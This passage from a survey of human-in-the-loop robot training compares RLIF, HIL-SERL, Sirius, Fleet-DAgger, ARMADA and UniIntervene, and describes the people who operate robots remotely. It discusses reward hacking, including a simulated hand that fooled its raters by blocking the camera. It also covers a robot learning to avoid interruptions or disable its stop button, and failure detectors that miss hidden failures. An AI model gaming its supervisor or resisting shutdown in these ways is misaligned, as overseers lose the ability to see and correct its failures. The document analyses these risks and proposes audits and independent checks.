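| Average reward per attempt | −0.02 | −0.01 |

B fails five times as often as A but gets half as many penalties, so RLIF would score B higher (ignoring discounting). A would score better only if the supervisor noticed more than a fifth of B's failures. If training happens to produce a movement that fails out of sight, the critic will rate it above one that sometimes leads to a visible problem, whether or not the robot intends to deceive anyone.

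RLIF's simulations couldn't show this very well because their simulated operator missed mistakes at random, independently at each step. With a 5% chance of missing each bad movement, it would miss three in a row about once in 8,000 times. But a person with a blocked view may keep missing the same mistake.

In RLIF, a falling intervention rate is weak evidence that the robot is doing the job properly, because the robot is trained to lower that rate. HIL-SERL's operators can treat a falling rate as a rough sign of progress, because their robot's reward doesn't come from interventions.

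In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained systems from people's choices between pairs of short clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people comparing clips couldn't take over, but the robot's reward depended in the same way on what they could see.

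None of the experiments on physical robots described above reports a comparable case. The closest is in *Res-HIL*, where a robot had to fit a lid into an opening, one edge first and then the other. A HIL-SERL policy sometimes pushed the lid straight through, which could have damaged the parts. Its success rate was 84% with those trials counted as failures, and would have been 100% had they counted as successes. The evaluators noticed the shortcut, so it was not a hidden failure. For physical robots, the only support for the objection is the argument and the simulated hand result. I think the argument is strong enough that a team using RLIF should check for the problem.

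### Catching what the supervisor missed

The most direct remedy is a separate success label. Under Res-HIL's rewards, if every attempt with a takeover ends in success, policy A would earn about 10 points per attempt and policy B only about 8.9, provided the label correctly marks B's 90 unnoticed failures. A, the better policy, would therefore score clearly higher.

But if the label had the same blind spot as the supervisor, those 90 failures would count as successes. B would then earn 9.999 points and A 9.998, putting B slightly ahead again. This could easily happen if the supervisor also labels the attempts, or if a learned success classifier uses a camera with the same blocked view. A picture of the finished part may not be enough for the lid either, because the label has to depend on how the lid went in.

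More cameras can remove some blind spots. OpenAI fixed the problem with the simulated hand by adding thick white lines to the picture as visual cues. On a real workbench, a second view from the side would make the same trick much harder. But no camera will show a cracked pin inside a closed plug, so some tasks need a force measurement or an electrical test.

The third option is to audit attempts in which nobody intervened. Policy B has 990 of these per 1,000 attempts, and 90 of them are failures. Someone who inspects 50 at random has about a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, provided the inspection can detect it. Pulling on the plug and testing the connection might reveal a failure, but watching the same video again won't help much.

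These audits should include attempts that looked normal, because the supervisor has already accepted those. Keeping some audit results out of training also makes sense. If every audit feeds into the reward, the robot may learn to exploit whatever the audits miss, and the team loses its final check.

### Can a robot learn as if nobody had interrupted it?

RLIF deliberately trains the robot to avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong had the opposite goal in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They wanted people to be able to stop a robot repeatedly without teaching it to avoid being stopped.

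In one example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut down the robot and carry it inside, so the robot earns nothing. Working outside therefore earns an average of 0.5 points, less than sorting indoors, and the robot learns to stay inside even when it is dry. The interruptions change what the robot learns even though nobody has attached a penalty to them. In a worse case, a robot might learn to disable its stop button.

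Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Suppose it moves into a new position, where its best next movement is worth 10. A person interrupts and makes it retreat, which is worth only 2. Sarsa, an on-policy method, learns from the movement that actually came next. Q-learning, an off-policy method, uses the best movement available. With no immediate reward and a discount factor of 0.9, their estimates for moving into that position are

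Sarsa: 0.9 × 2 = 1.8

Q-learning: 0.9 × 10 = 9

An interruption lowers Sarsa's estimate of the position where it happened but doesn't affect Q-learning's estimate. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning still learns the best policy for the original task in the long run. They also show that, with a simple change, Sarsa does too.

The proof assumes that there are finitely many situations and that the robot can get from any of them to any other, which means it can't break anything permanently. The robot must also try every movement in every situation infinitely often, with its learning rate falling in a suitable way, and it must have a correct reward for the task.

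The proof also requires the robot to ignore the stop button some of the time, though less and less often, which is unacceptable for a robot arm working next to people. The reason for the requirement is that if people always interrupted the robot in the same situation, it could never find out what would have happened next. Under one of the paper's schedules, the robot might obey 90% of the time after 100 visits to a situation and 99% after 10,000.

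Like Q-learning, HIL-SERL's critic estimates future reward from what the current policy would do next, not from what the operator did. But it uses neural networks, continuous movements and only an hour or two of data, so the proof doesn't apply. RLIF falls outside the result for a more basic reason. It has no separate task reward and puts the interruption into the reward itself, so Q-learning trained on that reward would learn to avoid interruptions.

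A separate danger signal could help RLIF as well as SiLRI. The robot would be penalized for ordinary takeovers but not for emergency stops, which would always work. The software shouldn't simply delete the attempts that ended in an emergency stop, because Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted attempts can itself introduce bias. Even so, the robot would learn less from the most dangerous moments, and the operator would have to choose the right control in a hurry.

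## Sirius and Fleet-DAgger: one person for several robots

All the training methods described so far need at least one person watching each robot. A company can afford that for an afternoon, but not in a warehouse where dozens of arms work all day and keep learning. If it has more robots than operators, it has to choose whether a person or the robots' software decides which robot gets an operator's attention.

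### Sirius: training during the working day

Sirius, which Liu and colleagues presented in *Robot Learning on the Job*, trains a robot while it works, but still needs one operator per robot. The robot starts with a policy trained to imitate 30 to 80 demonstrations. The operator watches the robot, takes over with a SpaceMouse when it goes wrong or is about to, and then hands control back. Meanwhile, a computer trains the next version of the policy on everything recorded so far.

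The policy learns by imitation, and most of the recorded steps are the robot's own, including its mistakes. Sirius therefore sorts the steps into four classes and decides how much of the training each class should get. The weight of a step is the share its class should have divided by the share it has in the recordings. In this example, the recorded shares are invented, but the rules come from Sirius:

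| Class of step | Share of recordings | Share of training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Corrections | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| The 15 steps before each takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| The robot's other movements | 75% | 40% | 0.53 |

Fifteen steps take about two seconds, which was the operator's average reaction time. The robot was probably already going wrong during those two seconds, so Sirius leaves them out of the data the policy copies. RLIF instead penalizes the last movement before a takeover. The fixed window is crude, though. If a bad grasp causes trouble only five seconds later, the policy will still copy the grasp.

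Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two real ones, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. After three rounds, its policies' success rate without human help was higher than that of the best earlier method, by 8% in simulation and 27% on the real robot. The share of steps under human control fell from round to round. But one operator made all the corrections, and each real-robot result comes from a single training run.

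During deployment, the operator and the robot together completed the task every time. This result reflects the operator more than the policy, because the operator can take over whenever the robot struggles. In *Mulligan* (2026), where an operator also watches every attempt, operator and robot together completed 98% of 1,009 attempts on three real tasks. The operator could not fix some mistakes, such as an object knocked off the table. The share of human control generally fell over the rounds there too.

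Sirius can also save storage by deleting old recordings, starting with the attempts that had the fewest interventions. On a simulated nut-assembly task, a policy trained on 500 stored attempts did at least as well as one trained on more than 3,000, and it learned twice as fast. But deleting recordings in this order is bad for oversight, because recordings of failures the operator missed are likely to be among the first deleted. A team could avoid this by keeping a separate archive.

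Sirius measures workload as the share of steps under human control. By the third round that share was small, but the operator still had to watch the robot constantly, so they couldn't take on a second one.

### Letting the robot ask for help

Sirius is human-gated, like HG-DAgger. In a robot-gated system, software monitors the robot and calls a person when a measurement crosses a threshold, so the person can do something else between calls.

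*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) combined two such measurements. The first is novelty, which is high when several versions of the policy, each trained on a different sample of the human data, output different actions. Kelly and colleagues measured their driving policy's uncertainty in much the same way.

The second is risk. A robot threading a ring over a cylinder has seen the situation many times in its demonstrations, but it can easily jam the ring. ThriftyDAgger therefore trains a value function, Q, to estimate the chance that the current policy will finish the task, with later success counting for a little less. Then

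risk = 1 − Q

The robot calls for help if either the estimated risk or the novelty of its situation is too high. The risk estimate is reliable only in situations similar to those in the training data, which is one reason the software also needs the novelty test.

A person sets a budget for how often the robot may call for help. With a budget of 1%, the software sets the novelty and risk thresholds so that only 1% of the situations visited so far exceed each one. In the ring task, novelty triggered calls at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. The thresholds therefore depend on how much time people have, not on how much danger is acceptable. If a company cuts the budget, its robots will continue working in situations where they used to call.

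In simulation, the ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded without help in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for copying demonstrations. Without either the novelty test or the risk test, success fell to 49. But ThriftyDAgger used about twice as many human movements per training attempt as HG-DAgger, so part of the gain may come from the extra human data.

Hoque and colleagues then asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots each. With ThriftyDAgger, the participants played a card-matching game until a robot signaled for help, while with HG-DAgger they had no game and watched all three robots. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, so three robots were apparently already too many for one person to watch well in this task.

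Letting robots decide when to ask for help can also work worse than having a person watch them. With SafeDAgger, an older robot-gated method, the robots called the participants about 22 times per session and completed only 3.0 tasks.

### Fleet-DAgger: ranking the robots

If several robots need help at once, somebody has to choose between them. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, simulated 100 robots that shared one policy and 10 supervisors who could each help one robot at a time. Their best method, C.U.R., ranks the robots by constraint, uncertainty and risk:

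1. Robots that have already failed and can't continue, for example because they have fallen over, come first.
2. Next come the robots whose policy is most uncertain about what to do.
3. Last come those that seem most likely to fail soon.

The software updates the ranking at every step and sends each free supervisor to the highest-ranked robot without one. A supervisor stays for at least five steps to avoid constant switching. Early in training, C.U.R. leaves failed robots where they are, because a poor policy would soon fail again and the supervisors' time is better spent teaching. Leaving a failed robot in place is acceptable in a simulation, but not when the robot is a taxi blocking a junction.

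To compare methods, Hoque and colleagues defined return on human effort:

return = (people / robots) × total reward / (1 + human time spent helping)

Suppose 10 people help 100 robots, and each completed task earns 1 point. If the robots complete 1,000 tasks with 199 units of human time, the return is 0.1 × 1,000 / 200 = 0.5. If they complete only 600 tasks with 59 units, the return is 0.1 × 600 / 60 = 1. The second arrangement scores twice as high even though the robots complete 40% fewer tasks. The measure also leaves out time spent watching, and it counts damage only if the reward includes it.

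C.U.R. achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the methods it was compared with. When Hoque and colleagues varied the number of supervisors from 1 to 50, 10 supervisors gave the highest return, although larger teams completed more tasks. The robots failed faster than a single supervisor could reset them.

The supervisors in these simulations were programs that had perfect knowledge of every robot and could switch between robots instantly, with no network delay. The team also ran a test with two people and four real robot arms that pushed blocks. C.U.R. still performed best, but only by a small margin. One problem was that people often choose arbitrarily between equally good movements, so a policy trained on their choices looks uncertain even where it doesn't need help.

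### Larger fleets and fewer corrections

Newer systems test these ideas on real robots. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) uses a failure detector called FLOAT, which compares the attempt so far with every demonstration using the policy's embeddings, its internal summaries of the camera images. If even the closest demonstration is too different, the robot joins a queue and the next free operator takes over. The robot can also move back to an earlier position while a person puts the objects back.

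Yu and colleagues compared ARMADA with Sirius on four tasks over three rounds. ARMADA raised the success rate by 25.9% on average, more than four times the improvement with Sirius. It needed a larger share of human control at first, but that share then fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. In another test, three robots folding towels in parallel produced more than twice as many corrections as one robot in the same time, though somebody still had to be in the room to put objects back.

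*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) stops collecting corrections after an initial phase. On five tasks, policies trained only on demonstrations averaged 36.3% success, and HG-DAgger corrections from many robots raised this to 81.0%. After that, operators only marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the workspace. When an attempt failed, the software took up to three seconds of recording from just before the end and searched the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. The policy then trained more often on what the successful robots had done in those moments. Average success rose to 97.3% in tests on two robots that had supplied no training data.

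The largest fleet had 96 robots packing phones into boxes, which takes two to three minutes per attempt. If all 96 worked without a break, one would finish an attempt about every 1.6 seconds, and a person would have to judge the result and reset the scene each time. The fleet no longer needs skilled operators to make new corrections, but it still needs many people to do this judging and resetting. UniIntervene instead saves operators' time by having a model make most of the corrections.

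A robot in trouble doesn't always benefit from asking a person for help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) presents a system that estimates both how well the robot will do alone and how much a person could help. In a study with physical robots, the system improved exploration and reduced the supervisors' workload. Participants trusted a simple threshold rule slightly more than the system, probably because the rule responded to signs they could see, such as a robot that had stopped.

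### Ten robots and one operator

Suppose each of ten robots needs one minute of help after every 20 minutes of work. Each needs help for 1 minute in 21, or about 4.8% of the time. If their needs are independent and every robot gets help immediately, the chance that at least one of the other nine also needs help when one calls is

1 − (20/21)⁹ ≈ 36%

With only one operator, some robots have to wait, which makes overlaps more common. The table uses a standard queueing model in which working and helping times vary randomly around their averages and operators answer calls in the order they arrive.

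| Arrangement | Calls that have to wait | Average wait over all calls |
|---|---|---|
| Ten robots, one operator | 42% | 39 seconds |
| The same, with 30 seconds of delay per call | 59% | 1 minute 42 seconds |
| Twenty robots, one operator | 81% | 2 minutes 47 seconds |
| Twenty robots, two operators | 27% | 13 seconds |

In the first arrangement, the operator is free more than half the time, but 42% of calls have to wait. If the operator needs an extra half minute per call to connect over the network and work out what has gone wrong, the average wait more than doubles. Two operators sharing twenty robots do much better than one operator with ten, because either can help when the other is busy.

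Some requests for help are also more urgent than others, but ARMADA answers them in order of arrival. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that if every request takes equally long and only a person can resolve it, it is best to answer the most important one first. To do that, the software has to identify which request is most important.

A robot arm can often stop and wait for 39 seconds, but not when it is about to drop something. Remote help from a shared operator therefore works as a safeguard only if the robot can stop safely by itself.

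The calculation also assumes that the robots need help independently, which is doubtful when they share a policy. Suppose all ten get an update overnight, and the new version can't handle a batch of slightly different plugs that arrives in the morning. If all ten need help at once, the average wait is four and a half minutes and the last robot waits nine. If the new version then needs help after every five minutes of work, the operator never catches up, and each robot spends about half its time working and most of the rest waiting.

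The 96-robot run had a local fault about every 22 minutes, or one per robot every 35 hours, and faults took up only 1.3% of robot time. In one case, a robot lost the connection to a sensor while the others kept working. The system copes well with separate faults, but these figures don't measure what happens when an update makes the whole fleet worse.

A simple precaution is to update one robot first. In an eight-hour shift, it should call for help about 23 times. If it needs help after every five minutes of work, it will call up to 80 times, and the team can stop the update before the other nine robots get it. But this works only if the robot calls for help when the new version fails.

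### The failures that nobody hears about

An operator who waits for calls sees only the failures the software detects. Liu and colleagues chose human-gated control for Sirius to make sure tasks succeeded and people could trust the system. Yu and colleagues' tests show how much a robot-gated system can miss. The table gives the share of failed attempts in which each detector raised a warning and the share of successful attempts in which it raised a false alarm.

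| Detector | Hanging a mug: failures caught / false alarms | Pouring marbles: failures caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| FLOAT | 78% / 18% | 98% / 9% |
| Detector based on the policy's uncertainty | 36% / 8% | 43% / 4% |
| Comparison with the most similar demonstration images | 71% / 68% | 87% / 57% |

Yu and colleagues report that FLOAT averaged nearly 95% accuracy over four tasks, but it missed about a fifth of the failures with the mug. The uncertainty-based detector missed almost two-thirds. That detector also raised few false alarms, so an operator who relied on it would have received few alerts and overestimated how well the robot was working.

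Missed failures also affect training, because nobody corrects them and the policy gets no example of how to recover. Fewer calls could mean that the robot has improved or that the detector is missing more failures. Some warnings come too late to prevent a failure, because FLOAT reacts only after the robot has gone off course.

Raising more alarms solves only part of the problem. Suppose a robot hangs the mug successfully in 90 of 100 attempts. At FLOAT's rates, the operator would get about 8 calls for real failures and 16 false alarms. As the robot improves, false alarms make up a larger share of the calls, and the operator may start to take them less seriously.

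Supporters of robot-gated help can reply that people miss failures too. The participants who watched three robots without help from software got less done. *Attune* (2026), which tracks operators' eye movements, found that people watching several robots differ in where they look. According to the paper, designers have little evidence on how a robot should behave to get an operator's attention. It is therefore fairer to compare robot-gated help with a tired person watching ten screens than with someone who sees every failure.

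One remedy is random audits, as with RLIF. Yu and colleagues could measure FLOAT's missed failures only because they knew how every test attempt ended, including those without a warning. A company that checks only flagged attempts cannot calculate the same figure for its own robots.

Audits find common failures much faster than rare ones. Suppose a fleet makes 200 attempts a day, 10 fail, and the detector catches 8 of those with no false alarms. The other 192 attempts look fine, but 2 of them are failures. If someone checks 20 of the 192 at random, they have about a 20% chance of finding at least one of the two. Over five days, the chance of finding at least one failure rises to about 67%. That is fast enough for spotting a badly made box, but far too slow for a mistake that could injure someone.

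Assigning supervisors to robots at random doesn't necessarily hold back learning. Hoque and colleagues tested a random version of Fleet-DAgger that used about the same total human time as C.U.R., then ran the trained policies without further teaching. At turning a cube in a robot hand, the policy trained with random help completed 7,360 tasks and the C.U.R. policy 6,033. C.U.R. did better on the two walking tasks, by 771 to 746 and 257 to 207. This is indirect evidence about audits, since the supervisors were programs, and they taught the robots instead of looking for hidden failures.

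The other remedy is a monitor that doesn't share the policy's weaknesses. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) presents Sirius-Fleet, a successor to Sirius that uses a visual world model and separate anomaly predictors to warn the operator. Sirius-Fleet reduced human intervention, but the experiments involved only five operators, one type of arm and tasks where mistakes are easy to correct.

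FLOAT is only partly independent of the policy, because it uses the policy's own embeddings. After training with ARMADA, many of the remaining failures happened because the policy misjudged how a mug was turned or how deeply the gripper held a cup. If the embeddings don't capture these details, FLOAT may miss them too. A second detector that checks whether the policy's planned movements are consistent made little difference, perhaps because it relies on the same policy. The force measurements and extra cameras suggested for RLIF would be more independent, provided the policy doesn't use them.

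## UniIntervene: a model takes over most corrections

When a robot in one of these fleets gets into trouble, its software calls a person. UniIntervene, published in June 2026 by researchers at Nanyang Technological University and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, uses a second model to make most corrections instead. This model works alongside HIL-SERL during training. It takes control when the robot stops making progress and moves the arm somewhere more promising. A person takes over only if the arm is in danger or in a situation the model can't handle.

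*UniIntervene* argues that most of the operator's work in this kind of training goes into attempts that are making no progress but are not dangerous. This fits Teegavarapu and colleagues' finding that people tend to step in when progress stalls. A simulated operator that stepped in for this reason ranked six training methods in the same order as real people.

### How UniIntervene gets a robot unstuck

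Before training, the researchers fit a value function to recordings of earlier attempts. The target value rises evenly from 0 at the first step to 1 at the last in a successful attempt, and stays at 0 in a failed one. On new insertion attempts, the function's estimates averaged 0.53 for successes and 0.09 for failures.

During training, the software then repeats four steps:

1. It predicts what the cameras will show after the policy's next movement, and estimates the value of that situation.
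2. It checks whether the value has been rising over the last eight steps.
3. If not, it searches a memory of 120 recorded situations (240 for folding a towel) for the one most like the present. Each is paired with a much better situation that the robot reached soon afterwards, and this becomes the target.
4. A recovery policy, which learned by copying such recordings, makes eight movements towards the target. The ordinary policy then gets control back, unless the value still isn't rising.

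The check in step 2 uses this formula:

risk = (1 − V) × sum of 0.9^i × (0.005 − change in value i steps ago)

V is the current value, and i runs from 0 to 7, so recent steps count most. The software intervenes when the risk reaches zero. With a current value of 0.3:

| Last eight steps | Risk | Does the software intervene? |
|---|---|---|
| Value rises by 0.01 at every step | −0.020 | No |
| Seven rises of 0.01, then a drop of 0.01 | −0.006 | No |
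| Value stays the same | +0.020 | Yes |

A plug that briefly catches on the edge of its socket doesn't trigger a correction, but one that stays stuck does. A neural network estimates the risk, and the researchers also train the trigger on recordings in which a set of rules has marked declines, plateaus and sudden drops.

### What the 8.6% and the 57% mean

The researchers tested UniIntervene with one robot arm on five tasks. They compared it with HIL-SERL alone and with Failure-aware RL, which tries to predict failures and has its own recovery policy. The table gives the success rate over 20 trials, followed by the share of training steps in which a person had control.

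| Task | HIL-SERL | HIL-SERL with Failure-aware RL | HIL-SERL with UniIntervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking out an eggplant | 90% / 28.7% | 85% / 20.4% | 95% / 10.0% |
| Inserting a tube | 60% / 30.2% | 60% / 22.1% | 70% / 15.8% |
| Inserting a memory module | 85% / 32.3% | 75% / 27.9% | 95% / 12.1% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 85% / 30.5% | 80% / 21.9% | 90% / 10.9% |
| Folding a towel | 85% / 49.8% | 85% / 30.9% | 90% / 24.1% |
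| Average | 81% / 34.3% | 77% / 24.6% | 88% / 14.6% |

The paper reports a relative improvement of 8.6% in success. The success rate rose from 81% to 88%, or seven more successes in 100 trials, which could be chance. The cut in human intervention is also relative: 57% compared with HIL-SERL and 41% compared with Failure-aware RL.

*UniIntervene++*, a later paper from the same laboratory, supports the saving in human work but not the gain in success. On five tasks, three of them from the first paper, HIL-SERL and UniIntervene both averaged 83.67% success. People controlled the robot for 54.03% of steps with HIL-SERL and 18.84% with UniIntervene. However, UniIntervene's intervention rates for the tube and whiteboard tasks are identical in the two papers, while HIL-SERL's rate for the whiteboard task went from 30.5% to 63.11%. The second paper may have reused some of the first one's figures,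 so it is weaker support than a full repeat would be.

### AutoSERL: one demonstration as the corrector

AutoSERL, which Liu and colleagues presented in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* in July 2026, uses fixed rules instead of a learned corrector. A person demonstrates the task once and marks two recovery points on the recording. One is a safe position to return to. At the other, the object in the robot's hand is in stable contact with its target. The rules are:

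- **Guidance:** The software compares the gripper's position with a short stretch of the demonstration, which moves forward as the attempt goes on. If the gripper is more than 2 centimetres away, the software moves it back to the path, unless this would mean going backwards.
- **Recovery:** If the robot advances less than half a centimetre in 20 steps between the recovery points, the software returns it to the safe one and replays the demonstration up to the other.
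- **Switching off:** Once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, the software stops helping for the rest of training.

Too much help can hold the robot back. When Liu and colleagues removed the last rule on a drawer-opening task, performance peaked after about 19,500 steps and then got worse. Guidance without recovery was worse than no help, because it could lead the robot into positions where it was about to fail. With all three rules, the robot could improve on its teacher, learning to insert a plug in 54 steps from a demonstration that took 99.

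Liu and colleagues say that AutoSERL matches HIL-SERL on six contact-rich tasks. They measured how long each method trained before it succeeded in 50 out of 50 trials.

| Task | AutoSERL (minutes) | HIL-SERL (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug | 8 | 6 |
| Inserting a power plug | 8 | 8 |
| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 33 | 48 |
| Hanging up a correction tape | 25 | 60 |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 | 70 |
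| Opening a drawer | 45 | 45 |

These results support the claim for tasks that always start from the same position. HIL-SERL also had 20 demonstrations, while AutoSERL had one. But HIL-SERL's times depend on its operator, and Liu and colleagues report repeated training runs only for the power plug. A person still had to label the successes.

AutoSERL did worse in the *UniIntervene++* comparison, where it averaged 73.67%. In one attempt at moving a ring, the gripper closed without grasping it. AutoSERL put the arm back on the demonstrated path, and the robot carried on without the ring. Liu and colleagues designed AutoSERL for objects the robot is already holding, so this was a hard test for it.

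### UniIntervene++: learning when to help

UniIntervene's corrector doesn't change during training, even though the policy does. UniIntervene++, from October 2026, learns how to help while the robot is practising. A scheduler chooses between three options:

- **The policy** controls the robot without help.
- **Trajectory correction** moves the gripper towards a point on a successful demonstration.
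- **CodePolicy** follows a plan made for the task, using estimates of where the objects are. It can reopen an empty gripper and try again.

The scheduler is a value function that estimates how well each option will turn out. Its reward is the task reward minus penalties for using help and for taking a long time. When an option ends, the scheduler chooses again, so it also learns when to return control to the policy.

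If help always worked, the scheduler might never detect that the policy could manage alone, so the software regularly withholds help for a stretch. The policy passes a stretch if it completes the task, or if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far. The stretches get longer after several passes in a row and shorter after a serious deviation.

UniIntervene++ averaged 89.67% success, 6 percentage points above HIL-SERL and UniIntervene, and people controlled the robot for only 0.77% of steps. But the robot still had help for 56.04% of steps, almost all of it from software. HIL-SERL's robot got about as much help from its operator.

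As the policy for moving the ring improved from 0% to 88.33% success, its share of control rose from 35.78% to 90.51%. But the task-specific plans seem to matter more than the learned timing. Without CodePolicy, success fell to zero on both tasks tested. With all three options available but chosen at fixed probabilities, success was still 75% and 80%, compared with 88.33% and 85% for the full system.

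### Teaching is not the same as stopping

These systems automate much of the teaching. They detect when the robot is stuck, show it how to recover and add the recovery to its training data. They don't replace a person who can stop the robot before it causes harm.

Slow progress is a poor warning of danger. Suppose the arm is moving a memory module quickly towards its slot when a colleague reaches in to pick up a screw. The task is going well, so UniIntervene would not step in. AutoSERL's recovery rule also reacts to a stuck robot, although it has "safety" in its name. Its demonstrated path avoids obstacles that were present during the recording, but if someone later left a cup on that path, the guidance could steer the arm towards it.

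*UniIntervene* acknowledges that rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures still need a person. In UniIntervene++, a person can interrupt and override any of the scheduler's three options. The paper reports that most human takeovers happened early in training, when the policy was more likely to do something unsafe.

Software can do some of the stopping too. In Xiao, Xie and colleagues' *ENPIRE* (2026), AI coding agents ran the training on up to eight robot stations, and people did only the setup. If a robot leaves its permitted region, the attempt ends and the software resets the scene. A force limit on the gripper makes a badly aligned pin stall instead of breaking. With eight robots, the agents took about 40 minutes to reach near-perfect success at inserting pins, with up to eight retries allowed per attempt. These protections work when somebody can describe the danger in advance as a position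 or a force. They may not help if someone puts a hand inside the permitted region.

Software can also do part of the final check by deciding which version of a policy to keep. In *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, Yu (2026) tested this in simulation with a system that accepts a new version only if its measured improvement is large enough. With the stricter of two rules, the system wrongly accepted a version about once in 1,000 runs. But choosing versions by measured results gave success rates 5.6 to 10 percentage points lower than keeping the last one. Yu claims that the operator can leave, but doesn't claim that the software chooses better than a person.

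### When the corrector makes the same mistake

Automatic correctors rely on information from people and from earlier attempts. AutoSERL uses one demonstration and two marked points. UniIntervene uses recordings of successes and failures, and UniIntervene++ adds task-specific plans and what its scheduler learns during training.

*UniIntervene* warns that its recovery may be less reliable when a failure isn't in its memory. The researchers found close matches when they searched the memory for situations from the training recordings, but this test provides little evidence about new failures. It is also hard for a model to learn when a person would step in. In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026), a model trained to predict this caught only 17 of 36 new cases in which a person had corrected a robot inserting a marker.

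A corrector is most useful if it doesn't fail in the same situations as the policy. Suppose the policy goes wrong in 10 of 100 attempts and the corrector misses one failure in five. Two failures get through if their mistakes are independent, but all ten get through if both depend on a camera that doesn't capture the fault.

UniIntervene uses different neural networks from the policy but the same two cameras. UniIntervene++'s scheduler shares more with the policy, because it processes images with a frozen copy of the policy's image encoder. It also gets force measurements, which could reveal something the images miss. AutoSERL compares only positions, so it doesn't share the policy's visual mistakes, but it can't detect an empty gripper.

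The most serious shared error would be a success label that misses a kind of failure, as in the RLIF example. If the recordings count a memory module as inserted when it looks right but hasn't latched, UniIntervene's value function would rate that position highly, and its recovery policy could steer the robot there. UniIntervene++ also puts automatic corrections into the same buffer as human ones, so a bad automatic correction counts as much in training as a good human one.

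### What the supervisor no longer learns

Automatic correction could plausibly make people better supervisors. An operator who controls the arm for a third to a half of the session has to guide a plug while looking out for danger. If software handles the plug, the operator can watch the whole workspace. Liu and colleagues also point out that operators get tired and react at inconsistent speeds.

The opposite argument is that people learn how a robot fails by correcting it. Moving the ring took the longest to train of the UniIntervene++ tasks, at about 82,000 steps over 131 minutes. People had control for 0.30% of those steps, or about 25 seconds. Someone with so little practice may be slow to recognise an emergency or clumsy when taking over, and the cases left to them are the dangerous ones.

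The two arguments differ on whether people can learn as much from watching corrections as from making them. These experiments can't settle the question because none measured how well the supervisor noticed danger. The first argument is more convincing early in training, when the robot fails often and there is plenty to see, but the second is more convincing later, when a supervisor may go a long time without anything to do. The first also depends on the employer keeping the supervisor at that robot instead of giving them five more robots to watch.

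One compromise would be to leave a random tenth of the routine corrections to the person, who would then get regular practice at taking over. At the average rate of help in the UniIntervene++ experiments, the person would control the robot for about 6% of the session instead of less than 1%.

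## Training centres and remote staff: the people who operate the robots

Jianlan Luo helped design the way his robot learned, so he could spend an afternoon correcting it himself. Companies that need recordings of thousands of tasks hire people to operate robots full time, and few of these operators have a say in how the system they train works.

### Data firms in the United States

The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 on Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day making robot arms pour the same cup of coffee. He works at Encord, a San Francisco startup that records movement data and sells it to robotics companies for up to $1,000 an hour. He wears sensors on his hands and arms, and the robot copies his movements. After each attempt he checks for spills, empties the mug back into the pot by hand and starts again. To collect the data, Encord has built a furnished replica of an American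 home and a server rack where an operator plugs in cables all day.

When Flores spills coffee, he deletes the attempt. "Typically, we don't want any mistakes," he told the paper. He added that more than three mistakes in a row within 15 seconds make a recording bad, so a few smaller errors may remain in the data.

Tutor Intelligence, in Watertown, Massachusetts, runs 100 robots solely to produce data. Ten of the people who control them work in Boston, and the rest work in Mexico and the Philippines. The company wants the recordings to give Sonny, its robot for factory work, enough skill to start working for customers.

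### China's state-backed centres

China does this work on a larger scale, with public money. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 40 state-owned data-collection centres. Yang's 2026 CNN report, *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, says the country has announced plans for at least 60. An analyst told Yang that most of the humanoid robots mass-produced in China so far have gone to buyers who use them for training and research.

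At one centre run by a Shanghai startup, hundreds of young workers wear virtual-reality headsets and exoskeletons (frames that measure how their joints move), according to SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026). Hu (2026), in *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots*, found that the people doing such work include stay-at-home mothers, factory workers and a former food delivery rider.

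China Daily (2026) describes plans for a centre in Fujian province where people will guide robots through stacking cups, carrying parts and wiping tables. Each robot is supposed to work 24 hours a day. If operators work 40 hours a week, each robot will need just over four of them.

### Sixty people in Manila and 300 shops in Japan

Operators at a data centre control the robot throughout the task, while staff at Astro Robotics in Manila mostly watch. Their robots belong to Telexistence, a Tokyo company, and put drinks on refrigerated shelves in more than 300 Japanese convenience stores. According to Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*, which excerpts a Rest of World report, around 60 people monitor the robots day and night. When a robot drops a can, one of them puts on a VR headset and uses joysticks to help pick it up.

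According to Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan’s robots as AI jobs move offshore*, which draws on the same report, each worker earns $250 to $315 a month and looks after up to 50 robots, which run into trouble about 4% of the time.

It isn't clear what the 4% measures. If it is a share of time, an operator with 50 working robots would have two needing help at any moment, on average, which is more than one person could handle. NVIDIA cites an estimate by Telexistence that a busy shop restocks more than 1,000 drinks a day. If the 4% is a share of drinks, such a shop would need about 40 takeovers a day, and 50 of them would need one about every 43 seconds. So 50 is probably a maximum for quiet periods, or the robots stand idle for much of the day.

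If the 60 people are the whole staff and work 40 hours a week, about 14 are on duty at a time, each covering roughly 21 shops. That is far too many for one person to watch continuously, and anyone wearing the headset to rescue one robot can't pay much attention to the others.

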